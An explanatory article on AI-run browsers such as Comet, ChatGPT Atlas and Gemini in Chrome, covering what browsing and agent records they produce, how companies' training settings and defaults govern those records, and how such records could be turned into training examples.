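# Browsing histories from AI-run browsers as a source of training data

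## What an AI-run browser records

Since 2025, several companies that develop AI models have released their own browsers or built browsing tools into their chat assistants. The term *AI-run browser* means a web browser, or a browsing tool inside an assistant, whose operator also develops or deploys AI models. Such a product can record much of what a person does online, including which pages they visit, what the pages contain and how an AI system carries out tasks on them. A developer could use those records to train its next model.

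Training has two stages. A developer first has the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers after each batch to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. The developer then refines it on a much smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, such as good answers or completed tasks. Often the developer also lets the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Ordinary web text suits the first stage. The second stage can use records of someone completing a task on a website, but public pages rarely contain them. For example, a shop's page lists its shoes but doesn't show the clicks a customer made to buy a pair.

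### Browser, assistant, agent

An ordinary browser requests a page from a website's server, receives the page's code and displays the page on the screen. It stores a list of visited addresses, saved passwords and cookies (small files that keep a person signed in) on the user's device. The website's operator learns of the visit, and the browser's maker may too, for instance when a user synchronises history between a laptop and a phone. But the browser can work without sending the maker any of the page's content.

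An AI assistant in a browser is a chat panel beside the page. To answer a question about the page, its model needs the page's text. In most of these products the model runs on the company's servers, so the browser has to send the text there. An agent's model also issues actions, such as opening a tab, filling in a form or putting something in a shopping cart, and the browser carries them out.

### The products, 2025 to 2026

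Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, released the Comet browser to its highest-paying subscribers on 9 July 2025 and made it free to everyone in October 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, which ran only on macOS, on 21 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the browser had a ChatGPT sidebar, optional "browser memories" of pages the user had visited, and an agent mode for paying users.

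Atlas lasted less than ten months. OpenAI moved Atlas's browsing functions into ChatGPT and retired the browser on 9 August 2026, according to its article *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The exact day is in some doubt because a user interviewed for *297天后回收Atlas，OpenAI产品战略之变*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, had seen a notice inside Atlas that gave 6 pm Pacific time on 13 August. OpenAI's later help page, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, confirms the retirement but gives no date.

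Atlas has several successors, which differ in whose browser the agent uses. The ChatGPT desktop app for macOS and Windows has a built-in browser with its own cookies and sign-ins. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs users to the Chrome extension for Codex, the company's coding agent, for tasks that need their existing Chrome profile, open tabs and signed-in sessions. *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (Hawkins, 2026) also lists a ChatGPT side chat for Chrome among the replacements. Another successor, the cloud browser, runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes their laptop.

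Google added AI to its existing browser, Chrome. Its Gemini assistant reached desktop users in the United States in September 2025, and in 2026 Google added auto browse, which performs multi-step tasks. Auto browse came to Android phones in May. On 3 December 2026 Google opened it to subscribers of the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Microsoft had put its Copilot chatbot into Edge by early 2024 and added a fuller Copilot Mode in July 2025. Mozilla announced an optional AI window for Firefox in November 2025 and later renamed it Smart Window.

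Companies kept releasing new AI browsers in the second half of 2026. In July, a former Perplexity engineer launched Polar, a browser for automating workplace tasks, with $5.7 million in funding (Pal, 2026, *Former Perplexity engineer launches new Polar AI browser*). On 26 August, Anthropic added a browser to the desktop app of Claude Cowork, its tool for delegating work to the Claude model. Anthropic promises in *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* that the new browser takes nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses. In October, the Stockholm company Strawberry released version 1.0 of its browser for sales, recruiting and marketing teams (Stanciuc, 2026, *Swedish startup Strawberry launches AI browser for non-technical teams*).

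### One request, step by step

Security researchers at Zenity Labs took the Comet browser apart and traced its messages. Their undated study, *Perplexity Comet*, gives a detailed outside account of what happens when a shopper types a request such as "find running shoes under $100" into the side panel. The panel is a page from Perplexity's website. It sends the request to Perplexity's servers, where the model runs, and the servers stream the model's reasoning and reply back to the panel as the model produces them.

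When the task needs the browser, the same stream delivers instructions to the panel, which passes them to an extension, an add-on program that Perplexity ships with Comet and updates from its own servers. The extension then opens a second connection, which carries commands to it and results back. At the first shop, the command might be to read the page. The extension responds with the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers already produce for screen readers, in which each link, button and text box has a reference label. It does not send the page's full code, which would be long and mostly useless to the model. Other commands return the page's text in a plain format, and screenshots go over the same connection.

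The model returns a short instruction, such as to click the element labelled 32 or to type "running shoes" into the search box and press Enter. It can also specify a point on the screen by its coordinates. The extension checks addresses against a set of forbidden ones, including the browser's settings and password pages, files on the user's computer and any site the user has blocked. It then performs the action through Chrome's debugging interface, in a way that Zenity Labs considers indistinguishable from human input, and reports the result. The cycle repeats until the task is done and the model writes its final answer in the panel.

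In this design, the cookies and saved passwords stay on the device. The company receives the request, an outline or picture of each page the agent reads, and the result of each action. If the shopper has an account with the shop, the outline includes whatever the page displays to that account, perhaps a name, a delivery address or past orders. A second Comet extension gives Perplexity's web app access to the browsing history, the most-visited sites and the contents of tabs to make suggestions. The researchers confirmed that this access exists but did not measure how much data Perplexity collects through it or keeps.

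In OpenAI's cloud browser, the whole session runs on a remote computer that OpenAI provides, so every page the agent opens loads there and not on the user's computer. But according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent has no access to the tabs, history, passwords or cookies of the browser on the user's device. Google's Gemini Spark, an agent that can take on Chrome tasks, works in the user's own Chrome while the device is awake and may switch to a remote browser if the user shuts the device down, so the data from one task can end up in two places.

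### What reading leaves behind and what acting adds

These products can produce four kinds of record.

- *Browsing history* is the list of addresses a person visited, with times and page titles.
- *Page content* is the text, images and form fields of a page, including what is visible only after signing in.
- *Interaction events* are clicks, typing, scrolling and time spent on a page.
- An *agent trajectory* is the ordered record of one task done by an AI agent: the request, each page state, each action and the outcome.

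Someone who only reads, without using the assistant, still creates a browsing history. According to OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas*, Atlas kept this history in a log on the user's own computer. A browser also has to process the reader's scrolls, clicks and pauses in order to work, but the company does not necessarily store them. The Comet study does not report any upload of a reader's scrolls and clicks.

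Page content can also leave the device during plain reading if a background feature needs it, as browser memories did in Atlas. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* guide to data controls, as it stood in early 2026, OpenAI's servers summarised pages while the user browsed, with filters meant to keep out identity numbers, passwords, medical records and financial details. OpenAI promised to delete the page contents straight after summarising and the filtered summaries within seven days. It kept the resulting memory, for example that the user regularly shops for specialty tea at two named sites. People on macOS 26 could have the pages summarised on their own machine, without sending the contents to OpenAI. Users could also hide a site from ChatGPT altogether with a switch in the address bar. This is OpenAI's account of its own servers, and its documentation was inconsistent about whether memories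 were on by default. The data-controls guide presented them as opt-in, while the browsing-settings page listed them as on by default for new users. Diagnostic logs, which could include publicly known addresses, were also on by default.

All of this capture is technically avoidable. LastBrowser, an open-source browser from Austria, by default gives its assistant only the page's title, its address and any text the user has selected. *LastBrowser launches open-source browser with Sidekick* (Salivio, November 2026) reports that the assistant needs a permission that soon expires to read the full text.

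A trajectory is created only when the user asks the agent to act, and it may not appear in the browsing history. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes for launch day, pages that the agent opened were not added to the user's history. Chrome does add the agent's visits, with a Gemini icon beside them, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Even if the history is empty, the company may still have a record of the task, since the model needed the pages to work on them.

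Because the agent acts, a person can also take control from it and do a step by hand, which is called a *takeover*. In Chrome, the agent first presents a plan, the user starts the task, and a button on the tab lets the user take over at any time and later hand the task back. Gemini may also prompt the user to take over before it finalises a payment, accepts terms of service or creates an account. ChatGPT's cloud browser does so when the agent gets stuck. Reviewers for the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry could pause or stop the agent but found hardly any opportunity to take over mid-task.

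It is harder to establish how much of what a person does after taking over from the AI is recorded. Google explains how to take over and hand back control, but not whether it logs what the person does in between. OpenAI says that for sign-ins in its cloud browser, a secure form sends the username and password directly to the browser, the model does not receive them, and ChatGPT does not store them. So a trajectory may show that a person stepped in and what the page looked like afterwards, but not what the person did.

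The agent opens three shops for the shopper. The first has nothing suitable, the second has a pair at $89, and the third has a pair at $84, which the agent adds to the cart. The shopper then takes over, swaps it for a wide-fitting pair at $94, and pays. The table shows what each record would contain if the company kept it in full.

| Record | What it would hold | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing history | Addresses, titles and times for the pages of the three shops, if the browser lists the agent's visits | Reading; acting, in some products |
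| Page content | Shoes, prices, sizes and reviews; the cart; the name and delivery address at checkout | Reading, if a feature collects it; asking about a page; acting |
| Interaction events | The shopper's scrolling through the wide-fitting shoes, the click on the $94 pair, the typing at checkout | Whenever the person operates a page |
| Agent trajectory | The request; each page as the model received it; each search and click; the $84 pair in the cart; the takeover; the purchase | Only when the agent acts |

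A history of this errand would show three shops and perhaps a confirmation page. The trajectory would also contain the request, the pair the agent chose and the fact that the shopper bought a different one. It would include the reason only if the shopper typed it into the panel. Otherwise, anyone who reads the record later has to guess whether, for example, the shopper has wide feet or disliked the colour of the first pair.

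## Which terms and settings let browsing data into training

The record of the shoe purchase contains a request, a wrong choice by the agent and a correction by the shopper, all of which a developer might want for training. Whether the developer may use the record depends mainly on the *training setting*, which controls whether a company may train models on a user's data. Even with permission, the developer may discard the record, and users generally have no way to check whether it was used.

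The same shop page can fall under different rules depending on how it reached the company. In Atlas, for example, OpenAI did not by default train on pages that someone only read, but a page became available for training once the person asked the assistant about it.

### OpenAI's two settings in Atlas

Atlas had a general training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which came from ChatGPT and covered chats. A second setting, "Include web browsing", covered the content of the pages a user browsed. Users could turn on the second setting only if the first was also on. At the launch in October 2025, OpenAI said it would not train on browsed content by default.

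A shopper who kept the defaults and read pages from three shops therefore gave OpenAI no permission to train on those pages. But if the shopper opened the sidebar and asked which pair suited wide feet, the page became an attachment to a chat. OpenAI applied the general setting, which is on by default for personal accounts, to attached pages and to browser memories that informed a chat. Since those memories came from pages the shopper had read, some of what the stricter setting kept out could still reach training through a chat. Users could prevent this by turning off browser memories, hiding a site from ChatGPT or turning off the general setting.

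Even if a user had turned on "Include web browsing", OpenAI did not train on pages that blocked GPTBot, the crawler it uses to collect web pages for training. Website owners block a crawler with an entry in robots.txt, a public file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which parts of a site. Without this exception, OpenAI could have used its users' browsers to obtain pages that its crawler was blocked from collecting.

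The exception did less for users' privacy, because site owners block crawlers to control the copying of their pages. A small clinic that had never heard of GPTBot would not have blocked it, and its patients' signed-in pages would have been left unprotected. OpenAI also described the exception for browsed content and did not say whether it covered a page that the user attached to a chat.

### What replaced them

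The separate browsing setting seems to have disappeared when OpenAI discontinued Atlas. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists the general setting and separate controls for voice and Codex, but no "Include web browsing". Atlas users kept their ChatGPT conversations, but their browsing history did not transfer automatically. OpenAI's instructions for the move covered how to export bookmarks but not what would happen to pages that users had already released for training.

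OpenAI handles information from the websites that ChatGPT uses in the cloud browser according to the user's ChatGPT data controls. Free and Go subscribers cannot use the cloud browser, so most personal accounts with access are on the Plus and Pro plans, where the general setting is on by default. If the shopper has the cloud browser buy the shoes and has never opened the settings, OpenAI may train on what the agent read at the three shops.

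The Chrome extension has permission to read data on all websites. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, as of June 2026, OpenAI does not keep a separate complete record of what the user does in Chrome. It stores browsing activity only when the activity becomes part of the task's context, meaning the material available to the model. This includes text the agent reads from a page, screenshots, the agent's commands and summaries. The context does not include a page that the user reads in another tab and the agent never opens.

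Browsing history can also enter the context. The agent must ask each time before it looks at the history, and users cannot grant permanent permission. If the shopper agrees, entries relevant to the request become part of the task, which can include search terms and activity from the shopper's other signed-in devices.

The ChatGPT and Codex data controls both apply to whatever enters the context, so opting out may require changing more than one setting. Codex has its own setting, "Include environments", for additional context from the places where it works. Turning off the general setting or opting out through OpenAI's privacy portal does not change the Codex one. OpenAI does not explain whether a web page opened through the extension counts as part of an environment, so a cautious user would have to turn off both.

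OpenAI has not stated whether it trains on pages that someone only reads in the desktop app's built-in browser. Its July 2026 help page covers sign-ins, downloads and website permissions, but not training. *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, as of September 2026, doesn't cover training either. It describes tools that a website can offer directly to the agent, for example to update a shopping cart. The use of these tools appears in the conversation, so the general setting presumably applies to it. OpenAI has promised that pages read without any chat are kept out of training for the Chrome extension, but it has not promised this for the built-in browser, which is a separate product.

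On the Mac, ChatGPT can also get browsing data through Computer History, which lets it refer to a user's recent activity across apps and websites (Tarre, *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*, August 2026). The feature is off by default and requires ChatGPT's memory feature, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Users choose which apps and websites to include.

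### What turning off the setting leaves open

A user who turns off "Improve the model for everyone" keeps their chat history. The setting applies across devices for a signed-in account, but someone who is not signed in has to turn it off in each browser.

The opt-out applies only to new conversations, and it has an exception that few users would expect. If someone who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. Suppose the shopper's agent reads three shop pages and an email with a discount code, and the shopper then gives the shoes it found a thumbs up. The conversation that OpenAI may use could include text from the email.

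There are at least two documented ways for a complete chat to reach training after an opt-out. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, a review from August 2026, called the rating the only one, but OpenAI's November guide describes another. It applies to Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme that is part of Trusted Access, through which OpenAI gives approved users access for more sensitive work. Whatever the general setting, OpenAI may use content from Daybreak sessions on personal accounts to improve its models. OpenAI says it does this to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The exception affects few people.

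Deleting a chat is a separate step. In its October 2026 account of consumer data, OpenAI commits to removing deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the account and removed identifying details, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Authorised staff and contractors may read conversations to improve the models unless the user has opted out. They may also read them to investigate abuse, give support or handle legal matters, even if the user has opted out. OpenAI doesn't use temporary chats for training, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and the general setting applies.

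### Google's Keep Activity

Google's Keep Activity setting controls both saving and training. While it is on, Google saves the user's Gemini chats and information from websites the user visits with Gemini. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as of May 2026, Google uses this activity to develop its services, including by training generative AI models. Google does not say there whether the setting is on by default for new accounts, but in earlier versions it was on by default for adults.

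As soon as a user opens Gemini in Chrome, Google shares the content of the current tab with it by default, according to *Use Gemini in Chrome*. The user can then remove the tab. Gemini also receives any other tabs the user has shared, and some of the page content it uses may not be visible to the user. If the user asks it to find a page they visited earlier, it collects the relevant addresses from their Chrome history.

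Google is less clear about what it then does with the page. It stores "info from websites you visit" in the user's activity, which it may use for training. It also writes the page content "temporarily" to a separate log that does not appear in that activity. Google does not define what information it takes from websites or how long "temporarily" is, and it does not say whether it trains on the log. Page content and addresses from Chrome are also on Google's general list of data it collects, and it reserves the right to use that data to improve its generative models, so its terms do not clearly limit training to addresses and similar details.

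Even under the narrower reading, some page content would be saved, because Gemini's answers are part of the chat. If the shopper asks for a comparison of three pairs, the saved answer will contain the prices and sizes from the pages. Similarly, a summary of a medical letter open in another tab would contain details from the letter.

Google is also not explicit about auto browse. Its help page from August 2026 refers users elsewhere for information about what happens to their data, and Google does not say in its privacy notice that it trains models on auto browse trajectories. It is much more direct about a similar feature on Android phones, in which Gemini operates other apps. Trained reviewers look at screenshots from that feature, and Google uses them to improve its services if Keep Activity is on. The general terms probably permit the same for Chrome, but Google has not said that it does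 this.

#### Human review and retention

Google keeps saved activity for 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Human reviewers read some of the chats. They judge whether an answer was inaccurate, harmful or low-quality and propose a better one, which Google uses to improve the model. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity, because it can no longer link them to an account.

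With Keep Activity off, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them. But if the user sends feedback, Google may collect the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and content from connected apps, and use them to develop its models. The controls in Gemini's activity page also do not stop Google from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services.

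Gemini users who opt out also lose some functions. As of May 2026, Gemini could not use Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Docs, with Keep Activity off. The remote browser of Gemini Agent, an experimental feature, also required Keep Activity to be on. That browser collects screen captures, other page content, and cookies with sign-in information, all of which users can delete. ChatGPT users, by comparison, can refuse training and keep both their history and the cloud browser.

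#### Chrome's own AI features

Some of Chrome's AI features have separate defaults. Tab compare, for example, puts products from several open tabs into one table. According to *Tab compare*, an undated, unofficial copy of a Google help page, the default for consumers is "Allow feature and improve AI models". The feature sends Google the titles and addresses of the compared tabs, and Google uses the addresses to look up the products without taking the content of the tabs. Human reviewers may read the data to improve the models. So a shopper who has turned off Keep Activity could still contribute a small piece of browsing history by using tab compare.

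### Perplexity's changing policy

Perplexity's training setting is confusingly named "AI data retention". The company states in an undated help article that the setting is on by default for its Free, Pro and Max plans, and that Perplexity collects data for AI training while it is on. Turning it off affects only data collected afterwards, and users cannot have earlier training data deleted. Which?'s *How to stop AI chatbots from using your data* describes the setting as covering searches and conversations. The consumer group also recommends Perplexity's incognito mode to people who do not want searches linked to their account.

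Perplexity does not mention its Comet browser in that article. A request typed into Comet's side panel is a query like any other, so the setting should cover it. It is unclear whether the setting also covers browsing history or the page outlines that the agent sends to Perplexity's servers while it works.

Perplexity changed its privacy policy several times in 2026. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, tracked the changes, but its summaries may be unreliable because a language model writes them and no person reads them. In the May version, Perplexity described how Comet stores browsing data, website permissions and download records on the user's computer. On 5 July, ConductAtlas detected a thorough rewrite. Perplexity had renamed the document a Privacy Notice and explicitly listed Comet's browsing history and settings among the data it collects.

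Two smaller changes followed, on 23 July and 15 August according to ConductAtlas' *Comet Local Data Storage*. Perplexity first added a statement that it does not sell personal data or send users' queries and conversations to advertisers, then removed it from the top of the document. ConductAtlas found that the substantive protections remained elsewhere in the text, and Perplexity also promises in its help article not to sell data. The deletion is therefore no evidence that the company began selling data, though a reader who skims the opening will no longer see the promise.

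The latest version in the archive is from 19 October 2026. According to ConductAtlas, if a user links their account to Comet, Perplexity records their browsing history and engagement data, depending on their settings. It may use queries, uploads and the answers to them to improve its AI models. The summary's only categorical exclusion is for emails that Perplexity's Email Assistant analyses. This leaves Perplexity room to train on browsing history but doesn't establish that it does.

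### Anthropic, Microsoft and Mozilla

Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025. Since then it has trained on Claude conversations unless the user opts out, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026). It keeps the data for 30 days if the user opts out and for five years otherwise. In its privacy help pages of late 2025, Anthropic said it could train on data collected through its Chrome extension with the user's permission. A user of the extension who kept the default would therefore have allowed training on web pages as well as chats.

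Microsoft announced in August 2024 that it would train on consumers' Copilot conversations and on data from its Bing search engine and MSN news site unless users opted out. It initially excluded users in the European Economic Area. The announcement came almost a year before Copilot Mode in Edge, so it does not establish what Microsoft may do with the pages that Copilot reads or operates in that mode.

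According to its *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, Mozilla does not train models on people's interactions with Firefox's Smart Window. It keeps chat logs only with the user's permission and has people review them only with the user's consent. By default, Firefox still sends the user's browsing activity to Mozilla's servers, which process it to infer interests. This activity includes pages visited in ordinary Firefox windows but not private ones. Mozilla does not retain the data after processing, and the resulting memories stay on the user's computer until they expire.

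Mozilla relies on other companies' models, and the promise in its notice not to train applies only to Mozilla. When the shopper asks a question, Mozilla forwards it to an outside model with relevant memories and page content. The model's operator sees Mozilla's IP address, not the shopper's. If the user connects a model that Mozilla does not offer, the data goes straight to that model's operator, whose terms then apply.

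### Business accounts

Business customers' data, by contrast, is usually excluded from training by default. Unless an organisation opts in, OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or on data that passes through its API, which other companies use to build on its models. Under its Workspace terms, Google likewise does not train generative models on prompts, tab content or answers from Gemini in Chrome without permission, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, as of May 2026. Auto browse was not yet available to those managed accounts.

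Perplexity never trains on Enterprise data, and its agreements with its model suppliers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid them to train on it. In its help article, Perplexity describes these agreements only as a protection for Enterprise customers and does not say what its suppliers may do with data from consumer plans.

The boundary between the two kinds of account is not always obvious to users. An employee whose organisation lacks a qualifying Workspace edition can use Gemini in Chrome only under consumer terms. A Perplexity Enterprise customer keeps the protection against training if payment lapses but loses it by downgrading to a consumer plan, where the training setting is on until the customer turns it off.

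| Product and date of terms | Consumer default | Browsing data the rule covers | Exceptions and retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, early 2026 (closed in August) | Off for pages merely read; on for chats | Browsed pages with the extra setting; attached pages and memories with the general one | Pages that blocked GPTBot stayed out |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | On | Website information used for a task | A rating can release a whole chat despite an opt-out |
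| OpenAI's Chrome extension, June 2026 | ChatGPT setting on; default of the Codex setting not stated | Text, screenshots and history entries that enter the task | No storage of pages outside the task |
| ChatGPT built-in browser, July and September 2026 | Not stated for pages merely read | Presumably whatever enters a chat | Not stated |
| Gemini in Chrome, May 2026 | On for adults in earlier versions | Chats and information from visited websites; unclear for the page-content log | 18 months by default; up to 3 years after human review; 72 hours with the setting off |
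| Chrome's Tab compare, undated | On | Titles and addresses of compared tabs | Human reviewers may read the data |
| Perplexity Comet, October 2026 and undated help article | On | Queries and answers; unclear for browsing history | Excludes email content; opt-out not retroactive |
| Claude, August 2025 | On | Chats; also data from the Chrome extension, as of late 2025 | 5 years, or 30 days after an opt-out |
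| Microsoft Copilot, August 2024 | On | Conversations, Bing and MSN data; unclear for pages in Edge | European Economic Area left out at first |
| Firefox Smart Window, undated | No training by Mozilla | None | Chat logs kept only with permission |

### Whether users make an informed choice

European and American law set different conditions for valid consent. Whether people know what they have agreed to, and whether they would have chosen it, are separate questions from legal validity.

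In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They coded each company's documents using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, some kept the data indefinitely, and the policies often lacked essential information. The University of Michigan comments that such defaults leave users to work out how to opt out. The study covered companies' disclosures rather than their practices, and it concerned chatbots more than browsers. But the browser terms have similar gaps. For example, Google doesn't explain its page-content log, and OpenAI has no stated rule for pages read in its built-in browser.

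Clearer policies would help only people who read them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour. Nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. These figures may exaggerate how little people read, because students have little reason to be careful with a service they are testing for a study. People who give an agent access to their email might read more closely, though they would also have more to read.

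"Improve the model for everyone", "Keep Activity" and "AI data retention" all control whether data is used for training, but none of these names refers to training or browsing, so they don't help people who skip the policies.

If people do not read the terms, the default decides for most of them. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about further surveys. Of those who had to tick a box to be notified, 48% ended up on the list, compared with 96% of those who had to tick a box to opt out. Both groups faced the same decision, so the form's design produced about half of the second group's apparent consent.

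Being invited to a survey matters much less than sharing a browsing record, so the experiment can't predict how many people would let OpenAI train on theirs. The companies' help pages don't give the share of users who have changed a training setting. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that users who leave a setting unchanged agree to it. It also suggests that "Include web browsing", which users had to find and turn on, let far less data into training than it would have if it had been on by default.

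The companies argue that everyone benefits when they can learn from ordinary use. OpenAI writes in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026) that models improve through contact with real problems, and that users' content makes them more accurate, more capable and safer. Google similarly says it uses data to make answers safer and more accurate and to train new models to handle particular kinds of request. Sharing data by default also yields a broader sample. If only enthusiasts opted in, an agent might learn to serve people who like testing new software and do worse for people who only want to buy shoes.

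This is a reasonable argument for collecting data from many kinds of people, but a weaker one for doing so without asking them. A company could ask every user when they first start the agent, with neither answer preselected, and would probably still get a large and fairly varied sample. The business terms also show that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity can run these services without training on customers' data. Individuals who want the same treatment have to find the setting and, in Google's case, give up the remote browser.

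## How browsing records become training examples

Suppose the shopper has left the training setting on, and the developer wants to use the errand for training. The raw record is of little use because it mixes the request with three shops' menus and adverts, includes a choice that the shopper reversed, and doesn't show whether the errand went well. The developer has to turn it into examples that each pair a situation with the response the model should give.

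The makers of AI-run browsers have not said whether or how they turn their users' browsing records into training examples. But researchers at Google and OpenAI have published work on similar data, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has explained how it retrains a model several times a day on its customers' reactions. These accounts give a fairly clear idea of what the work involves.

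### From a log to a set of examples

An agent trajectory starts with the request and ends when the agent stops, but a browsing history has no clear beginning or end. In one evening the shopper might read a review of running shoes, answer an email, look up a bus and return to the shoes an hour later. A developer could start a new task after every half-hour without activity, but that would split the shoe search into two tasks. Starting a new task whenever the topic changes would keep the search together only if a model linked the later visit to the earlier one.

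Researchers usually avoid this problem by giving people tasks to carry out. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections made this way. Mind2Web contains 2,350 demonstrations on websites, averaging 7.3 steps each, and AndroidControl contains 15,283 on phone apps, averaging 5.5. Each Mind2Web task stays on one website, so the collection doesn't include errands that span several shops. The researchers acknowledge that real users also switch between applications and change their goals partway through.

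Each example needs a goal, since the right click depends on what the person wants. The agent's record includes one, "find running shoes under $100". If the shopper had bought the shoes without the agent, a model would have to infer the goal from the pages and clicks. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Efros and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as a research task, in which the model receives the actions and produces the instruction, the reverse of what an agent does. The Google researchers mention advertising among the possible uses, so a company might want inferred goals for reasons other than training.

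Cohen's team split the job between two models. The first summarises each step from the screen, the action, and the steps just before and after. Any speculation about what the person wanted goes into a separate field, which the researchers delete because it could mislead the second model. The second model reads all the summaries and states the goal in a sentence. The researchers scored these sentences by the facts they shared with the true goal, such as the destination and day of a flight. On Mind2Web, a small Gemini model scored 0.75 out of 1 with this method, and a much larger one scored 0.73 with a simpler method. The difference is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated scorings. Still, a model that small could run on the user's device, so a company could infer goals without collecting the screenshots.

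The second model initially learned to invent details, because the true goals used for training often mentioned things that the summaries had missed. When Cohen and colleagues removed those details from the training goals, the share of correct facts in the model's answers rose from 0.76 to 0.81, though the model also missed slightly more true facts.

Some goals cannot be recovered from a recording. When different people wrote down the goal behind the same recording, their descriptions matched for only 80% of web tasks and 76% of phone tasks. Someone may choose a flight for its price or its departure time, and the click looks the same. One AndroidControl task was to delete all emails from a certain sender. If there were none, the recording would not show that the person meant to delete anything.

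Even a typed request can be incomplete. A shopper might ask for running shoes under $100, reject the $84 pair the agent picks, and buy a wide-fitting pair instead. A developer could then have a model rewrite the goal as "find wide-fitting running shoes under $100". The agent's pick would now count as a mistake, although it satisfied the original request. If the shopper had rejected it only because of its colour, the rewritten goal would be wrong.

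#### Pages and actions

The developer has to reduce each page to a form that the model can use. It could store the page outline that an agent such as Comet's already works from. The outline takes little space but leaves out anything shown only in images, such as the colour of a pair of shoes. A screenshot shows the colour but takes more computing to process, and it usually omits the part of the page below the bottom of the screen.

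Cohen's team used screenshots, and for Mind2Web they cropped each one to an area around the person's click and drew a red box around the clicked item. This helps a model that has to explain the click, but if the model has to choose the click, the box would give away the answer and the crop would give a strong hint. A developer therefore can't train an agent on examples made for inferring goals without changing them.

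Next, the developer pairs each page with the action that followed. The pair needs the page as it was just before the action, because a screenshot taken a moment too late would show the result. The agent's steps are easy to pair, since the model returned one command for each page it received. A person's steps take more work. Typing "wide" into a search box involves at least four key presses, which the developer would probably merge into one action, and much of the scrolling is not worth copying.

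After a takeover, the person's clicks may be missing altogether. A model could guess the missing action from the pages before and after it. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, neighbouring screens helped the model understand a step, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.71 without them. But several clicks may separate the last page before a takeover from the first page after it, which makes the guess harder.

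The table shows some examples that a developer might extract from the errand. It assumes that the company recorded the shopper's clicks.

| Situation, in addition to the goal | Recorded action | Who acted | Problem for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shop's results, none suitable | Open the second shop | Agent | None, although the first shop was a dead end |
| Third shop's list of shoes | Add the $84 pair to the cart | Agent | The shopper reversed it |
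| Cart with the $84 pair | Open the wide-fitting range | Shopper | Reason unknown |
| Wide-fitting range | Choose the $94 pair | Shopper | Another shopper might choose differently |
| Checkout form | Enter name, address and card number | Shopper | Sensitive |

Finally, the developer labels the outcome and decides what to discard. The developer should remove the checkout step, or at least the personal details in it. OpenAI filtered the page summaries behind Atlas's browser memories and made no summaries on certain sites, such as adult ones, but it described these safeguards for memories and not for training. Whether to discard failed errands depends on the training method, because a model that learns by imitation should not copy failures, while one that learns by comparing successes with failures needs both.

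### Training on the text of the pages

In the simplest method, the developer ignores the clicks and adds the text of the pages to the material for next-word prediction, the first stage of training. For each word or piece of a word, the training program calculates the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Training lowers the average of these numbers. From a shop's page, a model might learn that a certain shoe comes in a wide fitting, but it would learn very little about how to buy the shoe.

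For a developer that already runs a crawler, the main attraction of this method is access to pages the crawler can't reach. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that GPTBot is not designed to get around paywalls or read password-protected pages. A signed-in user's browser regularly displays such pages. Many of them, like the shopper's order history, are private and would teach a model little of general use. Subscriber-only articles would teach it more, but their publishers may object.

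### Behaviour cloning

In *behaviour cloning*, the developer trains a model to predict the action that a person or a successful agent took in the same situation. The number that training lowers, called the loss, is

loss = average over all steps of −log p(action | page, goal, earlier steps)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded action. Suppose the shopper opened the wide-fitting range, chose the $94 pair and added it to the cart, and the model gives these three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.223, 0.693 and 0.105, and their average is 0.34.

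Most of the loss comes from the choice of shoe, so training can lower it most there. If the model's probability for the $94 pair rises to 0.7, the average loss falls to 0.23. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain of every recorded action. A developer would not want that here, because other shoppers would have good reasons to choose another pair.

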